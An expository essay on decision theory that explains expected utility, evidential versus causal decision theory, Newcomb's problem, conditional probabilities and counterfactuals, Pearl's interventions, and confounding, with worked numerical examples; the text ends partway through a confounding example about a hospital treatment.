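# Decision theory and conditional forecasts of what an act will bring

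## Expected utility and the probability of an outcome given an act

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the outcome of a choice is uncertain. Most of the philosophers, economists and statisticians who work on it start from the same method, which is to consider what each possible act might lead to, how good or bad each outcome would be and how probable it is, and then to choose the act that comes out best on average. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, describe a person weighing a major decision as asking what would happen if she performed each act. She can seldom answer with certainty, but she can give the probability of an outcome given an act.

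The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins with a student who ignores the probability of an outcome given an act when deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that studying is wasted effort if she is going to pass, and also if she is going to fail, so she does better not to study. Her argument compares only the effort she would spend in each case, as if the result were already fixed, but studying raises her chance of passing.

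### Acts, states, outcomes and utilities

An act is something the decider can choose. A state is a way the world might be apart from that choice, and an outcome is what the act and the state produce together. Leonard Savage illustrated this with an omelet in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first published 1954). Five good eggs are in a bowl, and a sixth, which may be rotten, lies beside it. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Which act turns out best depends on the state of the egg. Breaking it into the bowl produces a six-egg omelet if the egg is good, but ruins the other five eggs and leaves no omelet if it is rotten. Using the saucer protects the other five eggs but leaves a saucer to wash in either state. Savage identified an act with the full list of what it would bring in each state.

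Utility is a number for how much the decision-maker wants an outcome. Amounts of money can't measure this, as Titelbaum shows in *Decision Theory*. In his example, someone out on a cold night has no cash and needs exactly one dollar for the bus. A stranger offers either a dollar or a coin flip to win $2.02. The flip is worth $1.01 on average, but the first dollar pays for the ride home and the second adds very little utility, so it makes sense to take the sure dollar.

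The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains how choices among gambles can determine utilities. Suppose someone ranks a holiday in Amsterdam lowest, Bangkok next and Cardiff highest, and we assign Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, so a single utility has no meaning on its own, but the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities do.

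Expected utility is the average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a person who finds a mushroom that is 80% likely to be a tasty paddy straw and 20% likely to be a deadly death cap. If a good meal has a utility of +1, going hungry −1 and dying −100, then eating the mushroom has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2. Leaving it has an expected utility of −1, so the person should leave it. "Expected" here means "average", not "anticipated", as eating the mushroom would bring a utility of either +1 or −100. The person's choice doesn't affect which kind of mushroom it is, but a student's choices can affect an exam result.

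### Two ways to weight the outcomes

A later chapter of the textbook, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, puts numbers on the student's problem. These are her utilities:

| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 1 | −8 |
| Does not study | 5 | −2 |

Both numbers in the bottom row are higher than the ones above them, so decision theorists say that not studying *dominates* studying. The student is 90% confident that she will pass if she studies and 20% confident that she will pass if she does not.

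Savage's formula gives each state one probability, the same for every act. For an act A and states S₁, S₂ and so on, with u for utility:

EU(A) = P(S₁) · u(A and S₁) + P(S₂) · u(A and S₂) + …

If the states are "passes" and "fails" and p is the probability of passing, the expected utility of studying is p − 8(1 − p), or 9p − 8, and that of not studying is 5p − 2(1 − p), or 7p − 2. Not studying is ahead by 6 − 2p, which is at least 4 for any p. This is the student's bad argument in arithmetic form. Her opinion about how much studying helps cannot change the result, because the formula uses the same p whether or not she studies. She would also have trouble supplying p, because it depends on how likely she is to study, and she is using the calculation to decide whether to study. If she thinks she is as likely to study as not, her overall probability of passing is 0.55, halfway between 0.9 and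 0.2. If she is nearly sure to study, it is close to 0.9.

Savage saw the problem and, as Titelbaum notes, required the states to be independent of the acts. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in a theory he published in 1965, dropped the requirement and changed the weights. He used the probability of each state *given the act*:

EU(A) = P(S₁ | A) · u(A and S₁) + P(S₂ | A) · u(A and S₂) + …

The vertical bar is read as "given". The expected utility of studying is now 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. Studying is better, though not by much. If she had put the conditional probability of passing given that she studies at 80% instead of 90%, studying would have come to −0.8 and she should have gone out.

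Savage's formula can reach the same answer, provided the student describes the states differently. Savage had already met a smaller version of her difficulty in the kitchen. What if the cook does not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet? Then, he answered, there are four states and not two: the egg is good or rotten, and a rotten egg would or would not spoil the lot. The cook's ignorance about what an act would do becomes part of the description of the world. The student can do the same with her ignorance about what studying would do. Either she would pass whatever she did, or she would pass if and only if she studied, or she would pass if and only if she did not study, or she would fail regardless. Suppose she rules out the odd third case. The probabilities that fit her 90% and 20% are then these:

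| State | Probability | Utility if she studies | Utility if she does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pass either way | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| Would pass if and only if she studied | 0.7 | 1 | −2 |
| Would fail either way | 0.1 | −8 | −2 |

Studying has an expected utility of 0.2 + 0.7 − 0.8 = 0.1, and not studying has 1 − 1.4 − 0.2 = −0.6, the same as before. The dominance argument also no longer works, because studying is better in the middle row. Giving the odd case some probability would not change the totals, as long as the probabilities of the states in which she passes if she studies still add up to 0.9, and those of the states in which she passes without studying still add up to 0.2.

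In this example, the choice of formula does not affect the result. The two formulas agree whenever the act does not change the probabilities of the states, that is, whenever P(S | A) = P(S). The example assumes that her decision to study tells her nothing new about which row of the table she is in. If it does tell her something, we have to decide whether "independent" should mean that the act does not *cause* the state or that the act is not *evidence* about it. Decision theorists have split into two camps on that question.

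Redescribing the states has a drawback, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a smoker deciding whether to quit. The natural states are the lengths of life she might have, but smoking shortens life, so Savage's method needs states about how her body is disposed to react to smoke, and few people have ready opinions about that. The same entry raises a deeper objection, which is that Savage hoped to recover a person's beliefs from her preferences among acts, but to set up the table properly one must already know which states she believes to be independent of her acts. This is a serious problem for Savage's project of measuring beliefs. It matters less to someone who only wants to decide, but she should still notice that she got the 0.7 in the middle row by subtracting 0.2 from 0.9.

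Jeffrey's version can do without separate states altogether. One lists the outcomes an act might have and weights each by its probability given the act:

EU(A) = P(O₁ | A) · u(O₁) + P(O₂ | A) · u(O₂) + …

*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* recommends using the probability of an outcome given an act in cases such as a choice between £10 for sure and £20 on the flip of a coin, where nobody will flip the coin if you take the £10. It is hard to say what state an unflipped coin is in, but you know that the flip, if you choose it, has a one-in-two chance of paying.

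With the formula written this way, two people may disagree about what to do only because they disagree about P(O | A). Titelbaum gives Jeffrey's example of a country deciding whether to acquire nuclear weapons, knowing that its rival will do the same. War has a utility of −100 if both sides are armed and −50 if neither is; peace has a utility of 0 with the weapons and 50 without them. Disarming dominates, since it has the higher utility whether there is war or peace. However, a believer in deterrence who puts the probability of war at 0.1 if the country arms and 0.8 if it disarms gets an expected utility of −10 for arming and −30 for disarming. On these utilities, arming is better only if it lowers the probability of war by more than fifty percentage points. Two ministers who agree on every utility could still vote differently because only one of them believes arming has an effect that large.

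### Conditional probability and the called-off bet

The usual definition of a conditional probability is a ratio:

P(O | A) = P(O and A) / P(A), provided P(A) is above zero.

The probability that the student passes given that she studies is the probability that she both studies and passes, divided by the probability that she studies. If a classmate thinks it 50% likely that the student will study and 45% likely that she will both study and pass, then the classmate's probability that she passes given that she studies is 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9.

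A bet can measure this number. Theorists have long identified a person's degree of belief in something with the price, as a fraction of the prize, at which she is willing either to buy or to sell a bet on it (Rabinowicz and Eriksson 2012, *Interference Problem*). A ticket that pays $1 if the student passes is worth 55 cents to someone who thinks she has a 55% chance, at least when a dollar is a small sum to the bettor. In *Subjective Probability*, Jeffrey (2004) measures conditional probability by the fair price of a ticket with a refund. The ticket pays $1 if the student studies and passes, and nothing if she studies and fails. If she does not study, the bet is off and the holder gets the purchase price back. The classmate can therefore ignore the cases in which she does not study, and in the remaining cases a 90% chance of a dollar is worth 90 cents.

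Jeffrey shows that the price must match the ratio by building the same bet out of two ordinary ones. A ticket that pays $1 if she studies and passes is worth 45 cents to the classmate. A ticket that pays 90 cents if she does not study, which the classmate thinks is an even chance, is also worth 45 cents. Together, the two tickets pay a dollar, nothing or 90 cents in the same cases as the called-off bet, so they should cost the same, and both cost 90 cents. Suppose the classmate sold the called-off bet for 80 cents instead. A customer could buy it and sell the classmate a matching pair of ordinary tickets for 85 cents (the second ticket now pays 80 cents and costs 40). The payouts cancel in every case, leaving the classmate 5 cents poorer.

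Jeffrey nevertheless denied that the ratio defines conditional probability. Someone can be confident that a coin would have an even chance of landing heads if tossed, without assigning any particular probability to its being tossed. On his view, the conditional probability is a judgment in its own right, and the ratio is a rule that connects it with other judgments. This seems a fair description of many deciders, who have firm views about what would follow from each option but none about which option they will take. The ratio is also undefined for an act whose probability is zero, which is a problem when the person assigning the probabilities is the one who will act.

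The price of a called-off bet doesn't show why passing goes with studying. The classmate would pay 90 cents whether studying taught people the material or people who already knew it were just more likely to study.

### Conditional forecasts

A decider can get these probabilities from someone who knows more. When the student's tutor tells her that she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she does not, the tutor is giving her a conditional forecast. A conditional forecast is a set of forecasts of one outcome, one for each option she might take. A plain forecast of 55% could be well judged, but it would not help her decide whether to study, because it averages over both options. The believer in deterrence offers a conditional forecast of war, with one probability for arming and one for disarming. A decision market, which has a separate market in called-off bets for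 each option, can also supply a conditional forecast through its prices.

Events test only part of a conditional forecast. If the student studies, nobody finds out whether 20% was a good estimate of her chances without studying, and anyone whose bet was conditional on her not studying gets a refund.

The expected utility calculation takes the probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 as given, but the tutor has to estimate them. The tutor could use last year's results, but those students decided whether to study based partly on how they expected to do, so the ones who studied may already have differed from the ones who did not. This year's student will decide based partly on what the tutor tells her. If she consults only herself, her estimate of her chances helps determine whether she studies, and her studying is then evidence of what she believed. This leaves open the question of how to obtain the probability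 of an outcome given an act when the act depends on the beliefs of whoever supplies the number.

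## Evidence for an outcome and causes of an outcome

The phrase "the probability that she passes if she studies" can mean how likely it is that a student passes, supposing that she does in fact study, or how likely she would be to pass if she were to study. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with Germany's failed attempt to develop nuclear weapons during the Second World War. If Germany did in fact have nuclear weapons in 1944, then something must have prevented Hitler from using them, perhaps sabotage, since we know that he never did. But if the German attempts had succeeded, Hitler would probably have used the weapons, and the Axis might have won the war.

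In *indicative* supposition, we add something to our beliefs and change the rest as little as possible, much as we do when we learn a fact. In *subjunctive* supposition, we imagine a world that matches ours up to the relevant time, departs from it just enough for the supposed event to happen, and then develops by the usual laws. The conditional probability P(O | A) is the probability of O when we suppose A indicatively. Evidential decision theory uses this probability to calculate expected utility, while causal decision theory uses probabilities that reflect what the act would cause. The two theories gave the student the same answer only because we assumed that her decision to study gave her no evidence about which row of the table she was in.

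### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the standard example of a conflict between the theories in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. You face two boxes. A transparent one contains $1,000, and an opaque one contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already forecast your choice. If she expected you to take only the opaque box, she put the million in it, and if she expected you to take both, she left it empty. You know she is right 99% of the time, both about people who take one box and about people who take two.

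| | She expected one box | She expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let's say that money is all you care about and that your utility is proportional to it. With conditional probabilities, the expected utilities are:

EU(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

EU(two boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

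So an evidential decision theorist, or evidentialist, takes one box. But the predictor has already acted, and nothing you do now will change what is in the opaque box. In each column of the table, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. A causal decision theorist, or causalist, therefore takes both.

The predictor doesn't have to be nearly this good. If she is right with probability r about either choice, taking one box has an evidential expected utility of 1,000,000r, and taking both has 1,000r + 1,001,000(1 − r), which is 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r. Taking one box has the higher expected utility when 2,000,000r > 1,001,000, or r > 0.5005, which is hardly better than a coin toss. The threshold is this low because the million is a thousand times the sum in the transparent box. With $500,000 in the transparent box, the predictor would have to be right more than 75% of the time.

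That makes the problem more realistic than it looks. Although nobody can predict strangers' choices with 99% accuracy, many people could predict a friend's choices with more than 50.05% accuracy.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma between twins

A more familiar story has the same structure. The police hold two partners in crime in separate rooms, and each must confess or stay silent. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* uses these numbers for one prisoner, who cares only about her own years in prison:

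| | Partner confesses | Partner stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Confess | −5 | 0 |
| Stay silent | −8 | −1 |

Confessing dominates, since it saves her three years if her partner confesses and one year if her partner doesn't. Now suppose the two are psychological twins, who think so much alike that each is 80% confident the other will choose as she does. Calculated with conditional probabilities, the expected utility of confessing is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 0 = −4, and that of staying silent is 0.2 × (−8) + 0.8 × (−1) = −2.4. The evidentialist stays silent, and with these prison terms would do so whenever she was more than two-thirds confident of a match. The causalist confesses however confident she is of a match, because her partner is in another room and her silence won't affect what her partner does.

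Gibbard and Harper, and also the philosopher David Lewis, pointed out that each twin faces a Newcomb problem, with the other twin's choice in place of the prediction.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* defends functional decision theory, which holds that one twin can control what the other does. The theory treats a choice as the output of an algorithm that both twins are running. On this view, you control what your algorithm outputs, so you control your twin's output too. The functional decision theorist therefore stays silent, as the evidentialist does, but she doesn't regard her silence as mere evidence about her twin. A causalist will object that this kind of control involves no physical influence. How widely the argument applies also depends on how literally two people can share an algorithm, and 80% agreement falls well short of sharing one.

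### Formulas for what an act would bring about

Robert Stalnaker suggested the first causal formula in a letter to Lewis in 1972. He replaced the conditional probability of a state with the probability of a conditional statement. If A > S stands for "if I did A, S would hold", then:

EU(A) = P(A > S₁) · u(A and S₁) + P(A > S₂) · u(A and S₂) + …

To apply this to Newcomb's problem, let q be your probability that the predictor expected one box. Consider the statement "if I took both boxes, the predictor would have expected one". Your choice has no effect on her expectation, so the statement is true if she did expect one box and false otherwise, and its probability is q. The same goes for "if I took one box, the predictor would have expected one". The results are:

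EU(one box) = 1,000,000q

EU(two boxes) = 1,001,000q + 1,000(1 − q) = 1,000,000q + 1,000

Taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead of taking one for every value of q. Gibbard and Harper, who developed and published Stalnaker's suggestion, kept both quantities. They called the one based on conditional probabilities V, for an act's value as news, and the one based on conditionals U. They argued that U is the genuine expected utility.

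The formula needs a particular reading of "if I did A". Suppose someone took both boxes from an infallible predictor and left with $1,000. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, notes that many of us can hear both of these statements as true: "if you had taken one box, she would have predicted that, and you would have a million", and "if you had taken one box, she would still have predicted two, and you would have nothing". Causalists need the second statement, which holds the prediction fixed, but in ordinary English we sometimes let earlier events vary with the act. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of a man obsessive about getting eight hours of sleep. We might well say that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. The paper argues for taking one box, but it allows Gibbard and Harper to stipulate the reading they want. That seems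 right, since English usage can't settle which quantity a decider should maximize.

Stalnaker's formula also assumes that there is always a fact about what would happen. In Gallow's counterexample, someone offers to sell you, for $100, a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. It may be neither true that you would win if you took the bet nor true that you would lose. Both conditionals then have probability zero, so the formula gives the bet an expected utility of zero and permits you to take it, even though you would be certain to lose at least $99.

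Lewis and Brian Skyrms avoided the difficulty by averaging over hypotheses about what depends on the act. Lewis called these dependency hypotheses. Each one is a complete account of how the things the decider cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. The rows of the student's second table are simple examples. With K₁, K₂ and so on for the hypotheses, Lewis's formula is:

EU(A) = P(K₁) · u(K₁ and A) + P(K₂) · u(K₂ and A) + …

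Newcomb's problem has two hypotheses. Under K₁, the million is in the box, so you would get $1,000,000 by taking one box and $1,001,000 by taking both. Under K₂, the box is empty, so you would get nothing by taking one box and $1,000 by taking both. The hypotheses' probabilities, q and 1 − q, don't change with the act, so the totals are the same as Stalnaker's.

Skyrms let each hypothesis specify the factors outside the decider's influence, and then averaged within it over the things she might influence:

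u(K and A) = P(C₁ | K and A) · u(C₁ and K and A) + P(C₂ | K and A) · u(C₂ and K and A) + …

This works for the coin bet. If K includes the fact that the coin is fair, taking the bet has an expected utility of 0.5 × (−99) + 0.5 × (−100) = −99.5. The formula again contains a conditional probability, but this is harmless because K already settles everything the act might otherwise have been evidence about.

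Gallow proves that Lewis's formula and Stalnaker's agree when there is always a fact about which outcome each act would produce. Lewis needed only facts about the chances of those outcomes. James Joyce doubted that even those facts always exist. He thought, for example, that if you were to have one more child than you ever will have, there is no fact about the chance that she would become a dentist. He and Howard Sobel gave still more general versions of the theory to allow for such cases.

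These formulas also show why it matters how one divides up the states. Newcomb's problem can have the states "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong":

| | She is right | She is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither act dominates now. The predictor is right 99% of the time whatever you do, so the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and Savage's formula gives the evidentialist's values, 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for two. A causalist rejects the table because your choice affects whether the predictor is right. If she expected one box, you can make her wrong by taking two. Stalnaker's formula still works with these states, since the probability that she would be right if you took one box is q and the probability that she would be right if you took two is 1 − q.

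### Lewis's proof about conditionals

Lewis proved in 1976 that, however we interpret "if", the probability that a conditional statement is true can't always equal the conditional probability, so the two readings are not the same in general. He later restated and extended the proof in *Probabilities of Conditionals II*.

The core of the proof is short. Write A → C for "if A, then C", and suppose that P(A → C) always equals P(C | A), both for your present beliefs and for the beliefs you would have after learning something new. Imagine learning that C is true. The probability of C given A is then 1, so the probability of A → C must be 1 as well. Imagine instead learning that C is false. The probability of C given A is then 0, and so is that of A → C. But your present probability for any statement is the average of the probabilities it would have in those two cases, weighted by how likely you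 think each case is:

P(A → C) = 1 × P(C) + 0 × P(not C) = P(C)

Since P(A → C) was supposed to equal P(C | A), it follows that P(C | A) = P(C). No A would then be evidence for or against any C, at least where A leaves both C and not-C possible.

The student's exam shows what has gone wrong. Her classmate thinks it 50% likely that she will study, 90% likely that she passes given that she studies, and 55% likely that she passes. The proof would force 90% and 55% to be equal. Now suppose the classmate hears that she failed. The probability that she passed, given that she studied, drops to zero, but the probability that she *would have* passed if she had studied is still high. If her choice was independent of the rows in her table, 45% of the classmate's original probability was on her failing, and 35% was on her failing, not studying and being someone who would pass if and only if she studied.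 The probability that she would have passed by studying is therefore 35/45, or about 78%. The average of 100% (if she passes) and 78% (if she fails), with weights of 55% and 45%, is the original 90%. The conditional probability and the probability of the conditional were both 90% before the exam, but the news that she failed lowers the first to zero and the second only to about 78%.

The proof assumes that "if" keeps the same meaning as beliefs change. Pruss, in *Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities without Triviality*, shows that any probability assignment can be extended to include a new conditional whose probability matches the conditional probability, so the match is possible for one set of beliefs at a time. A different proposal of Lewis's may avoid the proof by measuring a conditional by its probability given what it presupposes. Daniel Nolan dismissed this proposal in 2026, and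 Schwarz replied that it is incomplete but does avoid the proof. Such a measure resembles the price of a called-off bet, which also ignores the cases in which the condition fails. It would preserve a link between "if" and conditional probability for indicative conditionals, but it would not help someone who wants to know what an act would bring about.

### Intervening on the act

Researchers who work with causal models write the causal probability as P(O | do(A)), the probability of O if A were brought about by intervention. Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, puts this quantity directly into the expected utility formula:

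EU(A) = P(O₁ | do(A)) · u(O₁) + P(O₂ | do(A)) · u(O₂) + …

A causal model is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probabilities of each effect given its causes. Vassend (2022) explains in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* that making A happen means cutting the act off from all its usual causes and setting its value to A. In the diagram, we delete the arrows that point into the act and leave the others.

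In Newcomb's problem, one natural diagram has an arrow from your character to the prediction and another from your character to your choice. The prediction determines what is in the opaque box, and the box and your choice together determine what you get. If we only learn that you took both boxes, we can infer your character from your choice, and from your character that the opaque box is empty. If we instead set your choice, we delete the arrow from character to choice, so your choice is no longer evidence about your character. The opaque box then has the same probability q of containing the million whichever act we set, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one.

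do(A) gives the same result as the formulas of Stalnaker, Skyrms and Lewis. Gallow describes it as another kind of "if I did A", which by stipulation holds fixed every variable except the act and the variables it influences. A complete setting of the variables that the act does not influence plays the role of one of Skyrms's hypotheses. In practice, a causal model has the advantage of providing a way to calculate the result, whereas Lewis's account of conditionals requires us to find the closest possible world in which A is true.

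Pearl thinks that causal models have settled the debate. He points out that people who chose by P(O | A) would avoid going to the doctor to make serious illness less likely, and would tamper with barometers to make storms less likely. These are good reasons not to infer causes from raw correlations, but a sophisticated evidentialist would also refuse to tamper with the barometer, since she knows that a reading she has set herself is no evidence about the weather. In Newcomb's problem, she can accept every arrow and number in the causal diagram and still deny that she should choose by P(O | do(A)).

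### Whether "causal" is the right word

The formulas depend on what would happen if one did A, which isn't always the same as what A would cause. Brian Hedden therefore argued in 2023 that *counterfactual* decision theory is better than causal decision theory in the strict sense. In one of his examples, you want a window broken and someone else's rock is already on its way to it. If you throw your own rock, it will deflect the other one and break the window. Your throw would cause the breakage you want, but the window will break anyway and throwing takes effort, so you clearly shouldn't throw.

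Gallow answers that "cause" covers two relations. Your throw would cause this particular breakage, and you might have to pay for the glass. But *whether* you throw has no influence on *whether* the window breaks, and causal decision theorists have nearly always been concerned with influence. Lewis and Skyrms wrote about factors outside the decider's influence or control, and only occasionally lapsed into talking about causing good results.

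Hedden also objected that an act can be valuable in itself. Suppose you can go for a walk, which you would enjoy, or sit at home before a dinner that someone has already cooked, with either cake or jello for dessert. A walk does not cause itself, so a theory that counted only effects would ignore the enjoyment. Gallow replies that Lewis's formula multiplies each probability by the utility of the hypothesis *and the act* together. If the walk adds 2 to your utility, cake rather than jello adds 2, and the two desserts are equally likely, the formula gives walking a value of 3 and sitting at home a value of 1.

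Hedden accepts that every existing version of causal decision theory gives the right advice about the window, so this part of the dispute is mostly about the name. The "causal" in the name refers to what a decider can affect.

### The case for taking both boxes

The dominance argument has three premises:

1. The opaque box already contains a million dollars or nothing, and your choice doesn't affect which.
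2. In either case, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one.
3. If one act has the better outcome in every state, and you can't affect the state, you should choose that act.

An evidentialist grants the first two premises and rejects the third. She thinks dominance is a safe guide only if the acts are not evidence about the states, and that the student who decided not to study was misled by dominance because this condition failed. The causalist answers that the student went wrong because studying would have improved her chances, whereas taking one box would not improve anything. Lewis called the evidentialist's policy "managing the news". Each side thinks the other has misunderstood the student's mistake, so the third premise can't persuade anyone who doesn't already accept it.

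*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* offers an argument intended to be stronger. Suppose a friend who helped prepare the boxes knows what is inside and has agreed to signal which choice would be better for you. She will signal "both" whether the opaque box is empty or full, because taking both gets you an extra thousand either way. You know her advice without seeing the signal, so the argument concludes that you should follow it. An evidentialist can reply that she will respond to news about the box when she gets some, and that until then her own choice is the best evidence she has. This reply is awkward because the evidentialist already knows what the advice would be.

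The evidentialist's position on information is more awkward still. If she looked into the opaque box, she would take both boxes whatever she saw, because her choice would give her no further evidence about its contents. If the predictor is equally accurate for people who look, she expects $11,000 if she looks and $990,000 if she doesn't, so she would pay up to $979,000 to keep the box closed. In Savage's theory, by contrast, free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision, and raises it if there is some chance that it will change the decision for the better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nielsen showed in 2024 that only causal decision theory respects the value of information. The evidentialist might reply that people who insist on looking go home with about $1,000, so she has good reason not to look. But this reply relies on the argument from riches,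 to which causalists have an answer.

The same entry reports a result by Bacon from 2022. The actual value of an act is the value of what would in fact happen if you did it. You don't know this value, because you don't know what is in the box, but you can average over the possibilities using your present probabilities. The average is 1,000,000q + 1,000 for taking two boxes and 1,000,000q for taking one. Bacon showed that only following causal decision theory maximizes this average in general, and he takes it to be the basic quantity that should guide action. An evidentialist will dispute that last claim. She also maximizes an average, but she calculates it after supposing that she performs the act.

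Vassend raises a problem for evidential decision theory outside Newcomb problems, in cases where the best act is one that makes no difference. A patient will probably recover by herself, and the only available remedy could harm her. She should do nothing, since that leaves her prospects unchanged. An evidentialist might take "makes no difference" to mean that P(recovery | nothing) equals P(recovery). But the overall probability of recovery is an average of the probabilities given each option, so if doing nothing matches the average, the remedy must match it too (unless she is certain not to take it). An act that is irrelevant to the outcome in this sense can therefore never be strictly best.

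One reply is that the evidentialist still gets the decision right, because the patient's chance of recovery is higher given that she does nothing than given that she takes the remedy, and the formula requires nothing more. Vassend anticipates this reply and answers that a complete theory should also capture why the act is best. How much this matters depends on what one wants from a decision theory, and someone who only wants to know what to do can accept the evidentialist's version.

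### The case for taking one box

Evidentialists have an argument for taking one box that needs no theory of conditionals. One-boxers put it to two-boxers as the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" People who take one box nearly always leave with a million dollars, people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand, and everyone involved can predict this. If the only aim is to get as much money as possible, a way of choosing that predictably gets less is a bad one.

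Lewis replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that he and his fellow two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational" before they chose. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* retells a comparison from Adam Bales. There are two buttons marked "dark" and "blonde", and pressing the one that matches your hair pays a million if you are blonde and a thousand if you are dark. People who press "blonde" end up much richer, but a dark-haired person would gain nothing by copying them. The comparison captures the fact that the contents of the boxes are already settled, but it fits the evidentialist's state of mind less well, since people generally know their own hair color and a person facing Newcomb's boxes doesn't know whether hers contain the million.

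In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has Erica, a one-boxer, debate Chloe, a two-boxer. Chloe comes to accept that rational choice is linked to money in the long run, but she concludes that the sign of rationality is how much wealth people create by their choices, not how much they have. In Newcomb's problem, each person would leave with $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking only one. Chloe's standard is reasonable for a causalist, but it relies on the causal comparison that Erica rejects.

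It may be a weakness in Lewis's reply that he has to describe the problem as a reward for irrationality, since a sensible person ought to be able to collect a reward that is public knowledge. Causalists can partly agree. Someone who hears about the game before the predictor has studied her should try to become a one-boxer, because that change in her character would cause the predictor to put in the million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a causalist can call this preparation rational while calling the act of taking one box irrational. The two judgments are consistent, just as it can be rational to take a well-paid job that involves behaving foolishly. But a perfectly prepared causalist would break her own rule by taking only one box when the boxes appeared.

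In Newcomb's problem, some people who hesitate when the predictor is 99% accurate become sure they should take only one box when it is infallible. The choice then seems to be between $1,000,000 and $1,000, since no two-boxer has ever found the million. Sobel argued that a one-boxer, though certain to get the million, would still have done better by taking both boxes. He was right that certainty does not change the structure of the problem, but his argument here relies on a payout of $1,001,000 that nobody will ever receive.

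Evidentialists also claim that their theory is simpler. It uses conditional probability, which has an exact definition, whereas philosophers still disagree about what causation is. In Jeffrey's theory, an act's evidential expected utility is the same as its utility, which measures how glad you would be to learn that you were going to do it. Causalists must therefore say that it can be rational to choose one act when you would rather learn that you were about to choose another. They will accept this, since they think the act that would be the best news may not have the best results. Some evidentialists try to keep the simpler theory and still recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Their argument, called the "tickle defence", is that a decider who knows her own motives learns nothing further from her act.

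Arif Ahmed, the best-known recent defender of the evidential view, has gone on the attack with a case in which causal reasoning leads to a certain loss. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billy offers Suzie a choice of two bets on a proposition P:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | $1 | −$10 |

In Gallow's version of the example, P is the proposition that the initial state of the universe and the actual laws of nature together entail that Suzie takes Bet 2. Bet 1 leaves her $9 better off than Bet 2 whether P is true or false. Suzie is sure that the laws are deterministic. She presumably has no influence over the initial state or the laws, so by the dominance argument she should take Bet 1. But if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1, whereas if she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1.

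Lewis's reply to the one-boxers doesn't help Suzie much. Two-boxers could say that there was never a million on offer, but Suzie is offered Bet 2, which she is certain to win if she takes it. She can insist that, given the way the universe began, Bet 2 would have cost her $10, but she knew before choosing that nobody who takes Bet 2 ever pays the $10.

Causalists respond in several ways, which don't all lead to the same bet. Some philosophers think that if Suzie had chosen differently, the early universe would have been different in microscopic ways. On that view she influences P, and causal decision theory recommends Bet 2. Others, including Lewis, hold the past fixed and imagine a tiny violation of the actual laws just before the choice. P then stays the same, and the theory recommends Bet 1. Fusco treats the laws as a kind of predictor and uses the fact that Suzie's probability for P should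 shift as she makes up her mind. Ahmed has other objections to causal decision theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that they rest on disputed principles, such as one about how to judge a whole sequence of choices. The objection from Suzie's case needs only a single choice. A causalist who wants her to win her dollar has to say either that she can affect the distant past or the laws, or that her beliefs about her own choice belong in the calculation.

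## Estimating the effect of an act from past choices

People often estimate what an act would bring about by looking at what followed when others did it. They then have to allow for differences between the people who chose the act and those who did not. If keen students both study more and learn more in class, the students who studied would have done better than the rest even if studying were useless. Keenness would then be a *confounder*, a factor that influences both the act and the outcome and so can correlate them even if neither causes the other. Confounding can also hide a real effect or make a helpful act look harmful.

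### A treatment that looks harmful

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients with the same disease, half severe cases and half mild. Severe patients recover 50% of the time with a treatment and 40% of the time without it. Mild patients recover 90% of the time with it and 80% without it. The treatment is scarce, so the doctors give it to 80% of the severe cases and only 20% of the mild ones.

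| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 200 of 400 recover (50%) | 40 of 100 recover (40%) |
| Mild | 90 of 100 recover (90%) | 320 of 400 recover (80%) |
| All patients | 290 of 500 recover (58%) | 360 of 500 recover (72%) |

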